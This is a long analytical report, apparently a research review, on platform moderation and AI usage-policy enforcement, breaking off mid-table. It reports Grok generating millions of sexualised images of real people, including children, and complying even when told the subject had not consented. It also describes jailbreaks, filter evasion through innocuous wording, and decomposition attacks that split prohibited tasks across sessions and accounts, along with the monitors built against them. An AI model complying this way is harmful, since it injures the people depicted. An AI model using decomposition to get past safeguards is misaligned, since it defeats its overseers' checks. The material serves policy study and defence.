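Demand for untrustworthy content may explain why the benefits are smaller than the changes in reach suggest. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that the average user saw relatively little content from untrustworthy sources, while a small number of people saw a great deal. Downranking protects people who would have come across a false story by accident, but many of them saw few such stories anyway. The heaviest consumers are more likely to search for the material or follow its sources directly.

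Seeing less toxic content may still change what people post. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users then posted less toxic content themselves. If that happened across a whole platform, everyone would see less toxicity, and the total effect could be larger than the experiment measured.

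The findings on belief do not necessarily conflict with the estimate by Allen, Watts and Rand that sceptical stories on Facebook discouraged millions of vaccinations. Most of that estimated harm came from unflagged stories, including accurate newspaper reports, which a 70% cut in untrustworthy sources would leave in place. People's intentions about a new vaccine are also probably easier to change than their long-held political loyalties.

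Some harms occur without changing anyone's mind. Threats harm the person who receives them whether or not they persuade anybody, and the Stop the Steal groups mostly gathered people who already agreed. For harms like these, reducing exposure or slowing organising is a benefit in itself.

### Do design changes cost too much engagement?

Platforms earn money from attention, so making a service less absorbing directly costs them money. In Stalinski's experiment, hiding toxic content reduced the time people spent on the sites and the number of ads they saw, and they shifted some of their use to sites the extension did not cover. An accompanying survey experiment found that toxic content makes people curious.

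The 2020 experiments suggest that how much user time a platform loses depends heavily on the design change. People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, and more on TikTok and YouTube. Iyer's primer puts the fall at 73%, but this seems to be a misreading, since elsewhere it says the control group spent 73% more time than the average American user. In the reshares experiment, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average user, and people who saw no reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares therefore reduced these users' time on Facebook by only about 5%, and they did not move to other platforms in significant numbers.

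Facebook was somewhat reluctant to accept such tradeoffs. Zuckerberg had weakened the "Sparing Sharing" proposal by 80%, and in March 2021 Facebook returned to its earlier ranking. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees claimed the company dropped its emergency safeguards for the sake of growth. The employees may have been right, but Facebook could also have had other reasons to end measures it had introduced for an election.

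The commercial objection can't always be decisive, because WhatsApp, YouTube and Facebook all changed their designs without being legally required to. WhatsApp acted after governments asked it to change features that people were abusing. Such pressure can also make inaction bad for business.

A company that acts alone also risks losing users to competitors, a risk that a requirement on all platforms would reduce. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default. The 2020 results suggest that Australians would spend less time on these services and see less abuse, but might see more content from untrustworthy sources unless platforms kept some form of downranking. Because the default would change for the whole country at once, researchers could also observe how publishers and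 users adapt to one another, which the 2020 experiments could not show.

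## How are AI usage policies enforced, and does the comparison with platforms hold?

WhatsApp, YouTube and Facebook changed how material spread after users had created it. An AI provider produces the material when somebody asks for it, so it can refuse before anything harmful exists. This avoids the delay before removal, which is one of a platform's worst problems. But much of what a provider's policy forbids depends on what happens to the material afterwards, and the provider usually knows less about that than a platform does.

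### What the policies prohibit

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 AI developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each named in 26 policies. Only 21 policies named harm to children, and seven named weapons. All 30 also banned illegal content, which makes these gaps smaller than they look. Anthropic's policy was the most detailed, with 69 restrictions, while two developers listed fewer than ten.

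Some current rules ban a kind of content, such as sexual material involving children. Others govern how people get access or what they do with an answer. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through another account. If a company uses Claude to screen job applicants or recommend medical treatment, Anthropic also requires it to have a qualified person review each recommendation and to disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on November 20, 2026, also prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review.

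To apply many of its rules perfectly, an AI provider would need to know facts that don't appear in the request, such as who is asking and why. Anthropic lets people look for security flaws in a computer system only if the owner has agreed. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, but a student who is cheating and a teacher who wants a model answer can type the same question. By contrast, Facebook's moderators could enforce the ban on the phrase "Stop the Steal" by reading the post.

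Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which bind people, from model behaviour policies, which determine what the model will do. A provider builds part of its usage policy into the model's behaviour by training the model to refuse, and adds classifiers (separate models that label requests or answers as permitted or prohibited). The rest of the policy exists only as written rules. For example, no classifier can check whether a doctor really read the model's recommendation.

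### From account to later review

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant built on Claude, and a customer asks for an email telling staff to use a link to confirm their payroll details by Friday. The table follows this request through a typical service. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle of the path, where one check covers the request and another covers the response.

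| Point on the path | How the policy can act there | Information available there |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The provider refuses, limits or closes it | Registration details and past requests, often only those of the app's developer |
| Application | The provider holds the developer to its terms | The app's purpose and customers, known mainly to the developer |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | The developer narrows what the model will do | The app's stated purpose |
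| Request classifier | It blocks the request or sends it elsewhere | The request, and perhaps the conversation |
| Model | It refuses, or answers in part | The system prompt and the conversation |
| Response classifier | It stops or edits the answer | The answer, and perhaps the request |
| Later review | The provider warns, slows or bans the account | Many requests together, and any reports from outside |

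The request doesn't show whether the link leads to the real payroll site or to a copy that steals passwords. The app's developer may know that this customer runs a payroll department, but Anthropic may know only which developer's account sent the request.

OpenAI used to control applications more closely by requiring developers to submit them for review. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not permit apps that generated tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. Two weeks later it dropped registration and said it would monitor for violations by automated and manual means. This changed the architecture as much as the policy, because OpenAI stopped deciding on each app and judged the traffic instead. It currently requires approval for services that pass on direct access to its models, but not for an ordinary app such as the writing assistant.

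Developers' models are also sold through resellers such as Amazon's cloud service, which offered models from at least seven developers when Klyman wrote. Each developer had its own policy, and Anthropic's differed a good deal from the others. Klyman found little evidence that such resellers were enforcing each developer's rules. Developers of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, have few ways to monitor use.

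### How well refusals and classifiers work

When the harm is visible in the text, automatic safeguards can work very well. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required about 24% more computing power.

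Results still vary between companies. In July 2026, testers attacked four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, which a determined criminal would readily pay. These were all attempts to defeat the safeguards. Plain requests are easier to catch than disguised ones, so the tests probably understate how often the safeguards stop people who simply ask.

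When prohibited requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day and 100 of them seek help with such weapons (both figures are invented). At the 2025 error rates, the classifiers would stop about 96 of the 100 but also block about 3,800 harmless requests, so roughly 97% of the blocks would be mistakes. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to treat a block as proof of a violation, and for providers to use the strictest classifiers only on subjects where one miss could be disastrous.

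Siddiqui and colleagues add that refusal training mostly suppresses an ability without removing it, so a new trick may bring it back. They recommend several layers of control because each fails in its own way. Outsiders can seldom check how well the layers perform. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. Nobody outside the companies could reproduce those evaluations.

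### Can a model tell marketing from phishing?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even a model nobody could trick would help people do harm. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, compares building a model nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email and an ordinary work email may both warn of a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the user doesn't have to show the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, including marketing emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can request accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They support this with a finding, like that of Allen, Watts and Rand,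 that true but misleading vaccine content did far more harm than false content.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also think a provider can judge an account after the fact far more easily than a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and a real attack may by then have revealed what they were for.

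Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They originally put non-consensual intimate images in the same category, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. They still think it worthwhile for models to refuse to produce any nudity. Whether a model should refuse when it lacks context therefore depends on how much legitimate use the refusal would also block, and refusing all nudes blocks much less than refusing all emails.

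In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepted a number of their points but objected to the blanket claim. He replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that finding the best place takes skill.

The payroll email supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a model that refused to write it would also refuse honest payroll departments. Their argument is weaker if the same customer also asks for a copy of the payroll site's login page. The request then includes the malicious part, and Anthropic's policy lists websites that mimic legitimate ones as phishing. But a careful attacker can build the page elsewhere and ask Claude only for the email.

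A request for detailed instructions on making a human pathogen more lethal supports O'Keefe's position. Siddiqui and colleagues would prohibit giving such instructions in any context, and refusing does little harm because very few people legitimately need them. A provider can also supply some of the missing context through accounts. Anthropic, for example, lets life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards.

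By 2025, as Wan and colleagues noted, several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough to release a model. That undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument for worrying less about models, which was that information on creating pathogens was already online and the hard parts lay in the laboratory. Their essay's other objection still has force. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, and a model that refuses to give pathogen instructions would still answer them.

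The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Refusals suit requests whose answers would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but they do little about fraud, cheating or deceptive campaigning, where the same answer is also useful to honest people.

### What the enforcement figures show

All 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which uses they prohibit. Only Anthropic met all five of the index's criteria on usage policies, which include publishing enforcement statistics, while OpenAI met three.

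Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. It bans accounts for misuse, but also for breaking its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported location, so the sixteenfold increase in bans doesn't mean that misuse grew as much. Like Facebook's count of removals, the number of bans doesn't measure harm prevented.

Anthropic reversed about 3% of appealed bans in the first half of 2025 and about 11% a year later. Perhaps it was banning people more carelessly or reviewing appeals more generously. Very few banned users appeal, so we can't tell from the reversals how many of the 11.4 million bans were mistaken.

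Users get little guidance on how to avoid a ban. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services, including Claude and ChatGPT. All six mentioned automated filtering without explaining how it worked, and none specified which violations would lead to suspension and which to permanent termination.

### Likenesses and differences

Platforms and AI providers also both put much of the responsibility on users. Klyman observes that social media policies hold the person who posts toxic content responsible, even though the platform's algorithm amplifies it. AI providers go further, since all six sets of terms made users solely responsible for the model's output. Pandit and colleagues object that the output also depends on the model and on system prompts that users don't control. Platforms mostly treat AI images posted on social media as ordinary user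 content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), so accountability again falls on the person who made or shared them.

An AI provider has the advantage of acting first, but it has to act almost instantly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that AI services display their output immediately, so no human moderator is involved at that point. A chatbot has to answer or refuse right away, whereas Facebook can leave a doubtful post up while someone reviews it.

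The provider also enforces its policy mostly in private. Facebook users can report posts they see, but often the only person who sees a chatbot's answer is the one who asked for it. Outside researchers could follow public posts through CrowdTangle, but they have no comparable tool for conversations with Claude. No company in the transparency index published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. A provider can estimate how many requests break its rules by sampling its own logs, but the logs don't show whether anyone sent the payroll email or fell for it.

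Klyman warns that closer enforcement means closer surveillance of users. A company that finds something alarming in the logs must also decide whether to tell anyone. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies under which American AI companies refer conversations to the authorities.

The two kinds of service overlap somewhat. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes proactive detection and user reports, much like a platform's, for those of its services that the European law covers. A social network with a built-in image model combines both kinds, because it generates content and also distributes it to an audience.

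### Which failures carry over?

The comparison with platforms only partly holds for harm that falls outside the rules. Facebook's rules on false claims did not cover an accurate story about a doctor's death. AI policies usually do cover the harm on paper, because they prohibit purposes such as fraud and deception, but the provider may lack the evidence to enforce them. Enforcing a ban on phishing exactly as written would stop the payroll scam, but the provider can't identify the scam from the email alone.

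The problem of late enforcement only partly applies to AI models. A refusal or a blocked answer comes before the harm, so the provider doesn't have to catch content while it is spreading through a feed. Account bans still come late, and in one respect they are worse than late removals of posts. Facebook can delete a post before some people have read it, but if Anthropic closes an account the day after Claude has written working malware, the customer keeps the malware.

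As on social media, chatbot users can find other ways around enforcement, but they don't rely on the links between users that Broniatowski and colleagues studied. People in separate chats have no such links for a moderator to cut. They can reword the request, open another account or use another company's model. Switching may even be easier than on social media, because a banned chatbot user needs only one working answer and doesn't have to regain followers as a banned Facebook page does.

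Of the problems platforms face, harm from a combination of permitted items applies most fully to AI providers. Facebook could review each Stop the Steal group as a whole. When someone divides a prohibited task among several accounts or companies, there is no such group to review, and each provider may have only a few harmless-looking requests.

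## What did Grok's image editing on X show about product surfaces?

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X sent its chatbot, Grok, more requests than ever before to undress people in photographs that other users had posted. Grok's account published the results in the same threads. Grok's maker, xAI, belongs to the same corporate group as X, so one owner controlled both the model and the network. The product surface (the place where people used the system) exposed the images to a large audience and to the people they depicted. But Grok also complied with requests that competing chatbots refused, so the episode is a poor test of whether bad design can undermine good refusals.

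### What the rules prohibited

xAI's (2025) acceptable use policy, effective that January, banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualising children and violating a person's privacy. It did not mention undressing anyone. X had its own rule. An older version, Twitter's *Non-consensual nudity policy*, covered explicit images shared without the subject's consent. Its examples included a face digitally placed on someone else's nude body.

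A sexualised picture of a child clearly broke these rules. A picture of a woman in a bikini was a harder case. Few people would call it pornographic, but she could fairly call it a violation of her privacy.

By August 2026 the companies had closed most of this gap. SpaceX now owns the group, and Grok's current policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to put them in a sexual context. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) bans creating or sharing content that sexualises an identifiable adult without explicit consent.

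### Several routes to one image model

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use Grok. People could tag the @Grok account in an X thread, and it replied there, publicly by default. They could also open a chatbot tab inside X, or use Grok's separate app and website. Images from the tab, the app and the website stayed private unless the user shared a link.

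The reply bot gained the ability to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July, xAI gave it a model that was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took the user to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X.

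The evidence points more to the reply bot than to the button, because the bot had been editing photographs for about eight months. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 article in which the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would publicly edit photographs on X to remove women's clothes.

The timing also fits the reply bot better than the button. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The button was available for most of the first period. On December 31, Elon Musk, who owns both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

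These counts leave out anything people made with the button and posted from their own accounts, so they don't show that the button was harmless. People may also have learned from the button that Grok could edit photographs. But the millions of images that outsiders counted came from the reply bot.

### How many images were sexual?

Three groups sampled the output of Grok's account. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images for the *New York Times* and checked a selection by hand.

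| | CCDH | *New York Times* | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing or covered in suggestive fluid | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million | None given |

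The two totals are closer than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same share held for CCDH's 3 million images, about 2.4 million showed women, which would explain half the gap between the totals. The rest could easily come from CCDH's two extra days, its broad definition and the newspaper's deliberate caution.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's calculation. CCDH classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexual and applied that share to some 4.6 million images. Sampling error hardly affects the total because the sample is so large, but it matters more for CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children, which is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

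None of these figures measures how many images lacked consent. They would include Musk's bikini picture of himself and a picture that a woman requested of herself. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

AI Forensics has some indirect evidence on consent. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. So about 93% of mentions came under somebody else's post. Most people were evidently not asking for pictures of themselves, but the author of a post is not always the person in the photograph, and these figures cover every kind of mention, including requests to check a fact. Bouchaud classed at least a quarter of the mentions as image requests. AI Forensics'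 *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) later mistakenly described all 50,000 as image requests.

### What each restriction changed

X and xAI told the Commissioner that they began investigating on December 28, but their first technical restrictions came more than ten days later. On January 8 (January 9 in some accounts), X limited image generation through the reply bot to paying subscribers. According to the technology site Cyber Daily, X argued that this would help it hold abusers accountable. AI Forensics replied that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

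Verified users accounted for 22% of the reply bot's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. By limiting who can make images, a paywall can greatly reduce the number of sexual images without reducing their share of the total.

On the evening of January 14, X announced that nobody, including paying users, could use Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics took measurements on January 13 and 14 and found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%, so most of the fall must have come before the announcement. The likely explanation is xAI's block on the reply bot, which xAI dates to January 8 in the Commissioner's report. But if that date is right, the paywall and the block began together, and the fall in share could partly reflect paying users asking for different things.

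To estimate roughly how much each measure may have contributed, suppose the reply bot made 100 images an hour (an invented total), 53 of them revealing. If paying users carried on as before, the paywall would leave 22 images, about 12 of them revealing. A block that then cut the revealing share to 10% would leave about two revealing images. On these assumptions, the paywall removed most of the revealing images, but paying users could still make them until the block took effect.

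X's own estimate was much less favorable. It told the Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X had not given the original total.

The block was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Gizmodo noted that different rules applied to the reply bot and the chatbot tab. According to a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, X also blocked both from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only where such images are illegal.

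Grok's app and website were a bigger gap. xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended its block to them on January 14. Conger and colleagues reported a week later that people could still generate sexual content there in private. In June, *Wired* found that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the companies removed them after *Wired* inquired.

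By then xAI had stopped non-paying users from generating images in the app's main image tab and said it had become better at detecting requests to remove or alter clothing. The Commissioner concluded that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over the images, the company again said that users had worked hard to get around its safeguards and that it had promptly tightened them.

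### Did users have to defeat Grok's refusals?

Most of the evidence suggests that users did not need tricks to get Grok to comply. Bouchaud documented it complying with blunt requests, some of them about teenagers, and AI Forensics concluded that simple prompts had been enough. xAI did have filters on requests and outputs, including classifiers that looked for words such as "child", but some users found ways around them. The company told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had used innocuous-sounding terms to avoid the filters.

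Reuters ran the clearest test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the subjects had not consented. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In late January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, too small a difference to show much improvement. It called the request inappropriate in only seven cases across the whole test.

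The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined every one. A chatbot can therefore refuse such requests when they are made plainly, though these models might still comply with disguised ones.

In the Reuters test, Grok usually made the picture even though the user had told it that the person had not consented. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in an intimate picture has consented, which is a real difficulty when a request, unlike those in the test, leaves consent unclear.

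Much of the harm therefore happened because the model's safeguards failed, and some because the rules didn't mention undressing. If the same reply bot had used a model that refused as ChatGPT did, most of the people who simply asked for these images would presumably not have got them.

The design would still have mattered for the requests that got through. A public bot that refuses 99% of 3 million requests still publishes 30,000 images. The real number would probably be lower, because people on X mostly saw others' requests succeed, and they would have stopped asking if they had seen them fail.

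### What the social network added

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older way of making such images into four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photograph of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it elsewhere. Tagging Grok under a photograph on X combined all four.

The first three steps were already fairly easy. Older face-swapping programs required considerable skill, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes how newer image models removed most of that requirement. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 200 "nudifier" services that let people with no technical skills make an intimate image from any photograph within minutes. Grok probably saved its users more effort in publishing the images than in making them.

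Conger and colleagues contrast Grok's 1.8 million images with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok clearly made far more public images in nine days than the forum had videos at its peak, but the counts aren't directly comparable because a sexual deepfake video takes more work than a picture of someone in a bikini. Nobody has counted what private nudifier services produce, so it's unclear whether Grok made more images than all of them together.

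Grok's own app offers a closer comparison, because xAI provided image generation there without automatic publication. According to AI Forensics, the app and website produced much more explicit material than the reply bot did, including full nudity and sexual acts. So people wanted such images even without a public audience. The privately generated images may have been worse in content, though the reply bot's public posting made exposure worse. xAI could not give the Commissioner a breakdown of harmful images from the app, so nobody can compare the totals.

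The reply bot also made it easy to target a particular person. Grok's reply appeared in the thread under the original photograph, where the subject, her friends and strangers could all see it, whereas someone who uses a nudifier may never show the picture to its subject. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests to Grok, and men who then asked for sexualised versions in the comments. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to an altered picture of herself by demanding that Grok delete it.

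Each reply also advertised the feature, because anyone reading the thread could see the request and its result, then post the same request under another photograph. This may help explain why use grew fourteenfold so quickly after Musk's post, though no study has measured how much of the growth came from imitation.

xAI had not assessed the privacy risks of the reply bot separately from those of Grok in general. It told the Commissioner that the bot was merely "an alternative means of access" to two existing services, image generation and posting on X. This was true of the data processing, but it ignored what happens when a single request does both. The Commissioner found that the bot needed its own assessment because everyone with access to a thread could see the result.

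The contrast with image tools that lack a social network is limited, because people often post those tools' output on social networks anyway. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* lists X among the places where such images circulate. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. Removing the reply bot would have separated making an image from publishing it, but people could still have made one with another tool and uploaded it.

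Because Grok replied publicly on X, researchers could at least sample its output within days and show that the share of revealing images had fallen. To study the app, outsiders had to test it themselves or rely on links that users had shared.

### What the reply bot still produced in February and March

Fontana and colleagues studied the reply bot once all the January restrictions were in place. From February 19 to March 27, 2026, they repeatedly sampled recent conversations from the page that lists Grok's replies. They collected about 2 million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. One researcher checked these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

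They could not verify consent either, but they checked whether users wrote as the person in the picture. Only 57 did, and excluding them gives 2.94%. Another 1,469 described the subject as someone else, which makes consent unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

This 3% isn't comparable with the 53% or 65% from January, because the earlier figures counted any revealing image, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. They also looked only at conversations in which Grok produced an image, so their results don't show how often it refused.

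The study can be used to test X's argument that charging users would make them accountable. If X was enforcing its paywall, all 839 people in the sample who asked for these images were paying subscribers. Of these, 170 were responsible for 857 cases, and nine people alone accounted for 309. Suspending each of the 170 after their first case in the sample would have prevented up to 687 cases, or 45% of the total. X told the Commissioner that it suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations, but it evidently missed many of them or acted slowly.

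The companies have also pursued some users outside the platform. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI sued a man in July 2026 who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children. xAI also reports suspected child abuse material to the American clearing house for such tips, but Harrison Dupré writes that more than 90% of those reports lacked information needed to make them usable.

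Several kinds of request succeeded. In 60% of the confirmed conversations, the user asked for more revealing clothing, and in 54% for a sexualised outfit. Only 5% specifically asked for swimwear, which X's January announcement had singled out. Users may have switched to outfits that the block didn't catch, but without earlier data this is only a guess.

Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Some users attached one picture of a person and another of a costume, so a text-only filter would have flagged little. Fontana and colleagues recommend that X check the whole conversation, including the attached pictures and the finished image, before Grok posts anything.

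## Why can a service that judges each request alone miss a harmful task?

Checking the whole conversation, as Fontana and colleagues recommended for Grok, works only if the conversation contains the whole task. People can also divide a prohibited task into permitted requests and spread them over several chats, accounts or companies. Researchers call this decomposition. A stateless safeguard, which judges each request without considering earlier ones, can't detect it however well it interprets language, because each request is ordinary on its own.

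### Ordinary requests from suspected job fraudsters

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes several suspected campaigns in which people used ChatGPT to prepare possibly fraudulent applications for remote jobs. OpenAI banned the accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that look harmless on their own. The applicants wanted to get a remote job under a false identity, but they asked for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions.

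As with phishing emails, refusing such requests would also mean refusing honest people, so any evidence of fraud would come from seeing the requests together. If one account prepares applications under six names, a reviewer has good reason to investigate after seeing all six, but none after seeing only one letter.

The provider might never learn where the link in the payroll email led, but when a task is divided across requests, it may already have all the evidence in its logs and lack only a way to combine it.

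### How much do the answers help?

Decomposition matters only if the answers add up to something the person couldn't easily get elsewhere. Brown and colleagues therefore measured uplift, which they define as:

uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate of a weak model alone

The weak model represents the free alternative, a downloadable model that will answer anything but knows much less.

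Their main test has 50 multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of candidates, and the researchers kept those that Claude refused to answer, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several stronger, more compliant models answered the same way. They used those shared answers as the answer key, so some "correct" answers may be wrong.

When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it got 1.3% right because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split the questions into parts, sent the parts to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the score was 50.6%.

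The uplift was smaller than the 49-point gap because the weak model alone scored about as well as guessing. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25% and the uplift would be about 26 points.

Dividing the questions improved results by avoiding refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, improved only from 77.7% to 81.2%. Dividing harmless questions that the models would answer anyway made the results worse. GPT-5 still refused about half of the parts, answering only 48.3%.

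Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones vary a good deal. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, by giving them the parts of two prohibited tasks in three ways. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a separate session. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not noticeably more vulnerable to separate sessions. An attempt counted as successful if it produced half of what the task required, and two tasks are too few to say much about misuse in general.

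A model can also recognise a risk and still give an attacker useful information. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided 600 harmful goals into five questions each. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%, the highest rate of partial refusal among eight models. A panel of AI judges still found that its combined answers compared well with other models' in usefulness to an attacker. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright, and its combined answers were less useful, so outright refusals seem to help.

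### Safeguards that remember earlier requests

A stateful safeguard judges each request together with any earlier ones it can connect to that request. The simplest kind keeps a record for each user.

Brown and colleagues first tested a standard classifier on single requests. Given one part of a harmful question and one part of a harmless question, it rated the part from the harmful question as more suspicious 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training it on similar examples raised this to 76%.

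The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest, because a user's harmless requests would otherwise push the revealing ones out of the record. The larger of the two models tested scored 71% when judging single requests and 86% when judging users. Its false alarms still rose considerably when misusers also made many harmless requests.

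Isak and Dressman keep a checklist for each user instead. Their system records each time a user obtains a new component of a known kind of harm, such as a form that captures passwords, and raises an alarm when the user has enough of them. Repeated requests for the same component and harmless activity add nothing to the checklist. The system also ignores the user's stated reasons, which is useful because anyone can claim to be a student. But experts have to write the checklist in advance, so the system can miss a kind of harm they didn't foresee.

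Both systems need to know which requests come from the same user. Isak and Dressman assume nobody splits a task across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person could, though opening accounts takes money and effort and may leave traces.

A monitor can also look for related requests across accounts, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues showed in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). Theirs works in four steps:

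1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspiciousness.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and adds it to the most similar cluster of earlier requests from all users.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious members.
4. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block.

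The last step is slow, but about 99% of traffic never reaches it. The researchers divided each of 50 cybersecurity tasks among several accounts, hid the pieces in harmless traffic, and compared their system with a monitor that checked one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Divided tasks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
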